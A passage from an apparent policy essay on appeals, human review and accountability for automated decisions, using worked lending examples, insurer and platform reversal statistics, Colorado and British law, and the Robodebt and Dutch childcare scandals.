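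A defender of balancing can reply that $L$ should include the applicant's loss of a chance to be heard. That corrects the calculation, but somebody still has to assign that loss a value, and a large enough saving would always outweigh it. Those who think a hearing is a matter of respect believe that the applicant is owed some minimum before the weighing starts. That could be as little as a chance to state her case and an answer that responds to what she wrote.

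There is some evidence that people value a hearing apart from its results. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students thought a procedure fairer when they could give their views, even if the person in charge had already decided. This is slightly alarming, since it means that an organisation could win goodwill with hearings that never change anything. A hearing before someone who can't alter the result doesn't treat the applicant as someone whose reasons count. The argument from dignity therefore also requires a reviewer with the power to correct mistakes.

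### 768 errors out of 8,000

The number of errors an appeals process corrects depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants, 8% of them (8,000) wrongly. If 12% of those wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 80% of their 960 appeals succeed, the lender corrects 768 errors and leaves 7,232 uncorrected.

Had the lender instead improved its system so that only 7% of the refusals were wrong, it would have prevented 1,000 errors, without anyone having to write a letter. Changing only the appeal rate gives these results:

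| Wronged applicants who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 | 7,680 |
| 12% | 768 | 7,232 |
| 25% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 50% | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 100% | 6,400 | 1,600 |

Appeals correct more errors than the improvement in the system does once about 15.6% of the wronged applicants appeal. The lender can probably raise the share who appeal with a clear letter and a short form, but it has a financial reason not to.

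Comparing costs favors appeals over rechecking every refusal. Suppose that 2% of the 92,000 rightly refused applicants also appeal, which adds 1,840 cases. At \$40 a review, the 2,800 appeals cost \$112,000, or about \$146 for each error corrected. Paying employees \$40 a file to recheck all 100,000 refusals would cost \$4 million, or \$4,000 per error if they found 1,000 errors. These figures illustrate Shavell's argument, but he was writing about courts, where better first decisions generally mean more work on every case. A developer who discovers that the lender's software misreads part-time income might prevent 1,000 errors with a week's work, and the repair costs the same whether the lender refuses 100 people or 100,000. The case for spending on better first decisions is therefore stronger for automated decisions than for courts. The lender can also repair the software and hear appeals,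 which would correct another 672 of the remaining 7,000 wrong refusals at the same appeal rate.

The average appeal rate of 12% can hide unfairness. If half of the wronged applicants are confident with paperwork and 20% of them appeal, while only 4% of the other half do, the first group gets 640 corrections and the second gets 128, even though both suffered the same number of errors. Better initial decisions would have helped people who never appeal.

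### Reading a reversal rate

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public Medicare scheme for older and disabled people, often require doctors to get permission before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of these requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

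So insurers changed roughly 380,000 denials, about 9% of the total, and about 3.6 million denials went unappealed. The 80.7% rate among appealed denials doesn't show that insurers also wrongly denied nearly 3 million of the unappealed requests. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, as Shavell's model predicts, and KFF notes that the original request may simply have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. We can't tell from the appeal figures whether 10% of the unappealed denials were wrong, which would be about 360,000 patients, or 40%, which would be about 1.5 million.

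The same goes for the invented lender. Suppose its reviewers mistakenly side with 92 (5%) of the 1,840 applicants it was right to refuse. It then reverses 860 of the 2,800 refusals that were appealed, or 31%, though only 8% of all its refusals were wrong. To learn the error rate among people who didn't appeal, it would have to check some of their refusals. If a careful check of 500 random unappealed refusals found 36 mistakes, that would suggest a rate of about 7%.

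The parties in *Mathews* disputed how to calculate the reversal rate. It was 58.6% if one counted only decisions that people had appealed to a hearing, and 3.3% if one counted all decisions. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in the privately managed part of Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes), and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. This newer analysis covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage isn't evidence that insurers became stricter. Rates also vary widely between companies. In the 2024 data, Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials and Centene reversed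 95.5%.

In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Success rates may be higher where appeals are rare because only people with the strongest cases bother to appeal. But people appealed just 6.6% of denials for hospital outpatient services and won only 22.2%, so the kind of service must matter too.

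Social media provides a much larger set of cases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months afterwards. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so users must have left the great majority unchallenged. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose rulings don't bind the platforms. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned about half of the decisions in the cases they closed.

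Many of these decisions involved no algorithm. Insurers use AI for some requests and staff for others, and platforms combine automated filters with human moderators. The numbers are good evidence that few people appeal and that many who do win at least in part, but they can't show whether software makes more mistakes than people.

### What people who appeal want

Some people don't appeal because they expect to be ignored. Sarah Myers West (2018) surveyed 519 social media users about having content taken down. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, report that 230 of them appealed and 245 did not. Some of those who didn't appeal had no idea how to, and others thought nobody would reply. They may have been right, because people who did appeal complained of missing instructions, no answer and no human being. (Her respondents had reported their experiences to a website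 that campaigns about online censorship, which probably explains why nearly half had appealed.)

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that they described much the same procedures for contesting algorithmic decisions as for contesting human ones. Only six submissions came from individuals, and companies, industry bodies and universities wrote most of the rest, so the finding is better evidence of what deployers expect to provide than of what people want in the abstract.

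In later experiments, reported in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso asked people who might be affected to choose between review procedures. The procedures differed in who reviewed the decision, whether the affected person could take part, and how long the review took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. They also thought human review with participation was the fairest, partly because it seemed most likely to go their way. Wanting a favourable result is understandable, but it is different from judging a procedure to be fair.

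*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) presented 267 people with a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. This is consistent with *What's the Appeal?*, because people can be unimpressed by an employee overseeing a system and still want to speak to a person when they are refused.

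In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several designs for appealing Facebook's moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made users see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, see the company as more accountable, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the purpose of moderation, its inconsistency and the use of automation. A reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address most of these objections.

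Two differences may explain why contesting helped in the loan study but not on Facebook. The loan study asked about a bank in a hypothetical case, while many people already have a settled opinion of Facebook. A loan refusal is also a single decision with a clear remedy, whereas the Facebook users were objecting to how the whole site was run. These studies measured what people thought of a procedure, not whether it corrected errors.

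### Inside the organisation or outside it

Lyons and colleagues (2019) use Australian administrative law as a model for reviewing algorithmic decisions. In Australia, someone who disputes a government decision usually starts with an internal review, in which the agency reconsiders the facts and can make a fresh decision. She may then go to an outside body that can do the same. A court can only check whether officials acted lawfully and, if they didn't, send the case back for them to decide again.

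The sequence makes sense for a bank too. An employee can correct a mistyped income in minutes, without a tribunal. But the employee works for the bank, may sit beside the people who built the system, and may have good reasons to avoid a reputation for overturning its decisions. An outside reviewer is more independent, but costs more, takes longer, and knows less about the bank's records.

An outside reviewer can improve decisions even in cases she never sees. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace plans have no such automatic step. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review first appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will check the ones they reject. That would help explain why insurers reverse 67%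 of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and under half in the other two markets. The three markets also differ in their patients, services and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. Whatever its effect on insurers, automatic referral also spares sick people the effort of appealing a second time.

Lyons and colleagues raise a question specific to software: whether an algorithm reviewing a decision would simply reach the same one. If the bank reruns the same model on the same file, it will get the same answer. Rerunning the model can be a useful review only if the file has been corrected first. A different model or person might catch the mistake, provided they don't start from the first answer and defer to it, as people with automation bias tend to do.

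### Must a person hear the appeal?

Many governments say yes, at least on paper. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, counts the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right. It separates three versions:

- a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer;
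- a right to opt out of AI decision-making beforehand and have a person decide;
- a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision.

If a loan applicant has a right to appeal, an employee reconsiders her application after the software refuses it. If she has a right to opt out, she must choose before she knows how the software would treat her, which is hard to do well. Suppose loan officers approve 60% of people like her and the software approves 70%. Opting out lowers her chance of approval, but she has no way of knowing these figures. Excluding software from the decision takes the choice away from everybody, including an applicant with a foreign accent who would rather take her chances with the software than with a loan officer. California's privacy regulations treat appeals and opt-outs as substitutes to some extent, because a business that offers a suitable human appeal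 might not have to offer an opt-out.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a person make the state's decisions. He examines several grounds for such a right: people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, machine decisions are badly reasoned or ignore the individual, and they harm society more widely. He finds none of these sufficient. People are biased and opaque too, and problems with a machine's accuracy are often easier to solve by improving the machine. He suggests that the evidence tentatively supports "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

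For example, suppose 1,000 people appeal a refusal, and 300 of them have a good case. Human reviewers recognise 210 of the 300, while a second, independent system recognises 240, and both wrongly grant the same number of other appeals. Requiring human reviewers, though meant to protect people who appeal, would leave 30 more of them with a wrong refusal.

Statistical calibration is too weak to replace an appeal. A system is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% repay. Suppose that 80% of all applicants would repay. A system that gives every applicant a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who would repay from those who wouldn't. Even a far better system can be wrong about an applicant whose file contains a mistake. A right to a good machine decision would therefore have to include correcting her file and considering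 what it leaves out, which is most of what an appeal does.

Two of the usual reasons for wanting a human reviewer have become weaker. Language models can now read hospital letters, which only a person could do before. And although people sometimes catch mistakes the system misses, the bail studies show that they also overrule it when it is right. The remaining reason is that someone has to be able to set the bank's rule aside when it plainly doesn't fit the case, and to answer for doing so. A bank could let software make exceptions, but an employee would still have to explain any that turned out badly.

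A bank could divide its appeals much as New Zealand's injury scheme divides its claims. Software could check appeals first, grant the clear ones, such as those where a payslip shows that an income was mistyped, and send the rest to human reviewers, so that only a person could reject an appeal. If the software granted 500 of 1,000 appeals, the reviewers would have twice as long for each of the others. The bank would lose money when the software wrongly granted an appeal, so it would want to test the software on old appeals first.

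This also responds to a practical worry. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), an article from the University of Melbourne, notes that human review might be far too much work for a deployer that makes decisions on a large scale. Its example of a missing appeal is the British exam regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to set grades when Covid-19 stopped exams in 2020 and gave students no way to appeal them. After protests, the government dropped the algorithm's grades in favour of teachers' assessments. If thousands of students had appealed one by one, reviewers could hardly have coped, and the real dispute was about the method. (*The right to human decision* adds that combined human and AI decision-makers will make it harder to say what counts as a human decision in the first place.)

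### The review duties in Britain and Colorado

Two recent laws give people a right to human review, but they use different tests for when it applies. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, if a significant decision was made without meaningful human involvement, a person can make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters whenever a system's output "materially influenced" them, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

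| | Britain | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Applies if an employee decided after seeing a score | No, if her involvement was meaningful | Yes, if the score materially influenced her |
| Limit on the right to review | No test of commercial reasonableness | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| What the reviewer must do | The Act doesn't spell it out | Has authority to change the decision, considers primary evidence, is trained, and doesn't default to the output |
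| Who can enforce it | The data protection regulator, and individuals in court | The attorney general |

Suppose a bank employee reads an applicant's file carefully, sees a low score, and refuses her. In Britain, the Act gives her no right to a review because a person was meaningfully involved, but in Colorado she can ask for one. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that a deployer can't avoid that law by having someone look at each output. Colorado's law also seems to require less reliance on the score than the European SCHUFA ruling, under which the lender has to draw strongly on it.

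If a program refuses her instead, Britain protects her better. The bank there has to provide human intervention, while a bank in Colorado may argue that a review isn't commercially reasonable. On 19 November 2026, the state's Department of Law adopted rules for assessing that argument. *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the relevant factors, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

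These factors closely resemble the *Mathews* test, with the harm weighed against the cost. But they omit the chance that the decision was wrong, which should matter most when an applicant sends in a payslip that contradicts her file. The factor about staff can also be abused. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers will have few qualified people available, and it shouldn't be able to turn her away for that reason.

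Colorado is much clearer about what counts as a review. Its definition covers understanding, other information and authority, three of the four things that make human involvement meaningful, but omits time. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the rules proposed in August went further. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker, not work under that person, and be able to review the case without the system's help. An October draft would also have made the deployer pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected the person's data, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Such a pause might have kept the Eldridge family in their house.

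Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at a hearing in October disagreed about whether a review is meaningful because of its independence and quality or because it changes the outcome. Quality is the better standard. If regulators judged reviews by changed outcomes, a bank could satisfy them by reversing every tenth refusal at random, and a bank with an excellent system would look bad. But a bank that never reverses anything should have to show that its reviewers would notice an error, for instance by planting mistakes for them to find.

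Applicants in Colorado can't rely on the law yet. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the company has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an order blocking the law, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Until 2030, he must also give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation, if possible, before taking action. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that the Department of Law believes the law doesn't apply to state and local governments. On that reading, someone in George Eldridge's position would have to rely on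 the Constitution, as he did.

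## Who answers for an automated decision

An appeal can correct one wrong decision, but it doesn't make anyone explain why a system produced many of them. That requires accountability, which *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

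If a bank's software refuses people loans, the actor who must answer for it is the bank or someone in it, and the forum they answer to could be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee. Organisations often provide some elements of accountability without the rest. A bank that publishes a report on its lending software has explained itself, but nobody gets to question the bank. An inquiry may question officials for months but have no power to punish them.

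Someone can be accountable for a harm without having caused it, deserving blame for it, or having to pay for it. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's income as 24,000 instead of 42,000, and the software refuses the loan. The clerk's slip caused the refusal. Her manager may deserve more of the blame, if he had doubled her workload and cancelled the second check despite warnings. The bank is legally liable, so it pays any compensation. The regulator then asks the new head of lending to explain the refusal, although she joined the bank after it happened. She did nothing wrong, but she is accountable because it is now her job to find out what happened and fix it, and she may face consequences if she doesn't.

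### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system changes its own behaviour as it takes in data, so the people who build and run it can't control or predict what it will do.
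3. Therefore, nobody deserves blame when such a system does harm.

Matthias thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The second premise is truer of single outputs than of a system's overall behaviour. A bank can't predict which good applicants its model will turn away next month, but it can test the model on old files and learn that about 8% of the model's refusals are wrong. If the bank then uses the model, it has chosen a result it foresaw. In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be responsible for the deaths that follow, because the commander controls whether it goes, even without controlling what it does there.

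That reply works best when the deployer knew about the risk or should have known. If a bank tests its model very carefully and the model still fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, it seems unfair to blame the bank, so Matthias's conclusion may hold in some cases. Daniel Tigard, who denied in 2021 that any such gap exists, points out that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can demand answers and impose consequences as well as judge character. The bank can therefore owe its customers an explanation, compensation and a repaired model, even if nobody there was at fault.

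Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, which is the one Matthias described, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain their own conduct to those it affects, as when a loan officer doesn't know why she refused someone.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an account of what officials did with a system.
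- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or don't act on it.

The last two can easily arise with software that doesn't learn. They also need different remedies from the first, since better record-keeping might close a public accountability gap without showing that anyone deserves blame.

John Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. If two patients need the last ventilator, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even if she chose well. Letting a machine decide could spare her that. Danaher's argument is plausible for choices where every option is terrible, but a deployer could be tempted to describe ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice. The hospital would also still have to answer for the rule the machine applies.

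### The nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, people will blame the wrong person, someone who had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

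A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits her description fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whose job was to watch the road and step in, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of probation. She was partly to blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency. Research on automation gives reason to expect such complacency in anyone who watches a usually reliable machine for hours.

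A bank employee who confirms a refusal every 72 seconds is in a similar position. If the refusals prove unfair, the bank can show that she approved each one. Blame can also shift from the person to the system. Albright's bail study suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a recommendation. A deployer should therefore decide who answers for the whole system, rather than let responsibility fall on whoever signs the individual decisions.

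### Robodebt's false debts

An Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded that people repay welfare benefits. Vredenburgh uses it to argue for publishing the rules behind decisions. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with tax office records of what employers had paid them over a longer period. If someone didn't explain a difference, the agency divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review, according to extracts from the official inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted.

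The fruit picker in the earlier example earned A\$26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and averaging gave her A\$1,000 in every fortnight. To see what that does, assume a simplified benefit of A\$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A\$150. She claims it only while she is out of work, and correctly receives 13 payments of A\$500. But if she had really earned A\$1,000 in those fortnights, each payment should have been

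$$500 - 0.5(1000 - 150) = 75.$$

The software concludes that she got A\$425 too much 13 times, and the agency sends her a bill for A\$5,525. She owes nothing.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging was likely to be wrong for the many people who don't work standard full-time hours. It was a particular problem for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) puts the total at 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people.

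Officials had compared the same kinds of records for years, but an employee used to look into each discrepancy before raising a debt. Robodebt removed most of that work, and the number of debts raised went from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The system also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to find old payslips to show they didn't owe money.

None of this involved a learning system. Anyone who understood the division by 26 could have foreseen the false debts, and Carney notes that the departments already held data showing that many recipients' earnings weren't steady. Matthias's argument doesn't apply because the people in charge controlled the scheme and could foresee its results. The public found the scheme hard to understand because officials kept its workings secret, so a simpler model would not have helped.

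### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

People who challenged these debts often won. Carney counts around 210 tribunal decisions that went against the scheme, and the government appealed none of them. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have led to a public ruling, whereas the first tier heard welfare cases in private and didn't publish its reasons. By accepting each loss, the government gave up one debt and kept using the same method on everyone else.

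The inquiry, a royal commission with powers to compel witnesses, found that the government deliberately avoided appeals. It said the department running the scheme "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department also often avoided issuing the formal decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal. Only about 400 of the 794,000 false debts reached the tribunal, so more than 99.9% would still have stood even if every appeal had succeeded.

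Going to court didn't immediately help either. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge little to rule on. A ruling came that November in Deanna Amato's case, when the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that her debt was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had already investigated Robodebt in 2017 but left doubts about its legality out of the report.

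A tribunal ruling settled only the case of the person who brought it, and nobody had to apply its reasoning to anyone else. Australia has since partly changed this. A new tribunal, opened in 2024, can publish important welfare rulings and refer recurring problems to ministers and departments, and a department must report within three months on what it has done. The first referral concerned income that officials had apparently assigned to the wrong fortnights, and the department had already paused recovery of the affected debts.

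But Carney points out that the law doesn't guarantee that a department will fix the problems it reports on. The tribunal can also refer only problems that reach it, and it failed to detect that a different system, which automatically cancelled unemployment payments, had been operating unlawfully since April 2022.

### Who paid and who was punished

The Australian government refunded or cancelled about A\$1.75 billion in debts and paid A\$112 million to settle a class action. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A\$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people can take a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or have their losses assessed individually and wait until at least mid-2028. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the average is about A\$3,800 per person.

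The second settlement followed from what the inquiry discovered. When Justice Murphy approved the first one in 2021, he called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration but wasn't convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) quotes him as preferring, in general, to suspect "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Two years later, the royal commissioner described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Both examined the same scheme, but the commissioner had questioned the officials under oath and read their emails, and a forum that can't get such evidence may judge more mildly than the facts deserve.

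Deciding what should happen to individuals took longer. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate but began an investigation the following April. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

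The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister. It blamed the departments' shortcomings for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to investigators, and the remaining evidence was too weak. It also cannot impose sanctions itself, according to its statement quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*.

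The Australian Public Service Commission can impose sanctions. In 2024, it found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but only those still employed could lose pay or rank. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that the service could at least make a formal declaration against people who had left.

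Both corruption findings were for deceiving other officials. Nobody was found corrupt for sending out false debts. That may be a correct reading of the law, since a bad policy isn't necessarily corrupt. But it leaves responsibility for the harm spread among lawyers who left critical advice in draft, managers with savings targets and ministers who didn't ask enough questions. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Each person contributed a little, so each can plausibly blame someone else for the result.

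The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, complained in September 2025 that the people who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held accountable. This is partly unfair by Bovens's definition, because ministers and senior officials had to explain themselves in public to a commissioner who questioned them and judged them harshly. Goldie's complaint is stronger when it comes to consequences, since most of them suffered little more than damage to their reputations.

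### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Officials often demanded the full amount over a small error, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

Unlike Robodebt, this scandal involved a learning system. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that gave applications a risk score and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but got no information about why the model had selected them. Opacity therefore did more damage here than in Australia, and the official's review gave applicants little protection.

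Even so, the worst harm came from the all-or-nothing rule that ruined families. People applied that rule, while the software helped select which families to investigate. The highest administrative court upheld the rule for years, until 2019, so Dutch parents who appealed tended to lose. Australians who appealed won, but their wins made no difference to other people's cases.

The political consequences were larger than in Australia, at least at first. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. But the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government a year later. When a whole cabinet resigns, the public sees that someone has accepted responsibility but may not learn which official should have stopped the demands.

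### When one mistake follows a person everywhere

A single department made the mistakes in each of these scandals. In the private sector, a mistake can spread because many companies buy the same software or data. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender usually isn't a serious moral wrong, because the person can try another. They say it becomes one when the same flawed system, or several systems built on the same data, shuts the person out of a whole range of opportunities.

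Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, about one person will be refused by all three, compared with 100 if the lenders share one model and make the same mistakes.

| Lenders that wrongly refuse a person | People affected, unrelated mistakes | People affected, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
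| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Both cases produce 300 wrong refusals, so each lender's accuracy is the same. But with a shared model, 100 people can't get a loan anywhere. An appeal to one lender would not help them with the other two, and a regulator checking each lender separately would see a normal error rate. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas had a similar problem when she found another woman's drug charge in the files of at least ten other companies.

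To find errors of this kind, someone has to compare several deployers and count the people they all refuse. Lenders could then use different models, or have a loan officer review applicants whom other lenders have refused. But different models may be less accurate than the best one, and sharing information about refusals could itself count against people. Correcting the shared source would probably be easier. That is one reason the SCHUFA ruling is useful, since an applicant who can challenge the credit agency doesn't have to challenge every bank that buys its scores.

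### Audits

An audit can find errors even when nobody complains. If a fifth of the debts in a scheme are false and an auditor checks 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are sound is $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%. A few days' work could therefore have exposed an error as common as Robodebt's. But the auditor would have had to check the debts against payslips, because the software's division was correct and a test of that alone would have passed every debt.

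Random audits are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If one debt in 1,000 is false, a sample of 30 will miss the problem 97% of the time. Appeals work better for rare mistakes because the person with the unusual file knows about it. A deployer needs both, and when an appeal succeeds, it should search its records for other people with the same error.

An auditor also needs some independence and power. Carney doubts that departments will correct themselves when a faulty scheme saves money, and he favours regular audits by an outside office. The royal commission recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that departments publish their algorithms for experts to examine. The government issued a consultation paper in November 2024 but, by Carney's account, didn't return to the subject until July 2026.

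### Collective claims

A class action lets people share the cost of a lawyer and of proving that a method is unlawful. It also makes it harder for a deployer to end the case by cancelling one person's debt, as the Australian government did with Masterton's. The Australian class action settlements achieved far more than 210 separate tribunal rulings had.

But they were slow, and the 2026 settlement pays only people who registered for it. The 125,000 who registered are under a quarter of the 526,000 people with false debts, although some of the others may not have been eligible. Refunds and cancellations reached many more because the government already knew whom it had billed. When a deployer's records identify the people it harmed, it should generally repay them without waiting for a claim.

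Settlements also tend to leave open who was to blame. The government agreed to the 2021 settlement without admitting liability, and the money came from taxpayers rather than from anyone who ran the scheme. Large fines on companies, such as the one the Dutch authority imposed on Uber, have the same limitation.

### Named responsible officers

One solution to the problem of many hands is to name in advance a person who must answer for a system. Since 2016, British banks have had to assign important functions to particular senior managers, whom regulators can fine personally. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly.

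Naming the person who will answer for a decision gives that person a reason to take care before anything goes wrong. A manager who knows she will have to defend a debt scheme in public has a reason to ask for the legal advice in final form and to read the tribunal's rulings. The royal commission's proposals would give her some help through a three-month limit on leaving legal advice in draft and a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention.

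The named officer could become another crumple zone. A deployer could choose a junior compliance manager, give her no budget, and dismiss her after the first scandal. She should therefore have the authority to suspend the system, access to records of its errors and appeals, and enough seniority to resist people who want to keep it running for the savings. Naming her also shouldn't excuse anyone who lies to her, as Withnell did to his colleagues in the other department.

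An Australian system for assessing older people's needs shows that the people held responsible for a decision can still have little authority over it. In October 2026, the Ombudsman criticised an algorithm that determines how much support people receive at home, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in the Guardian. The Ombudsman also found that the agency in charge had not carried out the royal commission's recommendations on transparency. The assessors who enter the data can't change the result themselves, even if they think it is clinically wrong. An older person who gets too little help will most likely complain to the assessor, who can only refer the case to the health department.

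## A test for sorting guidance from decisions that must be contestable

The questions below combine the arguments so far into one test, meant to help deployers and lawmakers decide which safeguards a system needs. The test is a proposal, and no court or regulator has adopted it.

### When disclosure is enough

Start with one person whom the output affects, and ask three questions in order:

1. Does she both receive the output and bear the outcome?
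2. Can she decline cheaply, and does she know it?
3. Does the system serve her ends?

If the answer is yes each time, the output is acceptable guidance. The deployer then only has to tell her that software is steering her, roughly toward what, and whether anybody paid for the recommendation. Real control takes more than this, including some skill at judging the output, but advice is still advice if she lacks that skill. The same questions then apply to anyone else affected, since one output can be guidance for one person and a decision for another.

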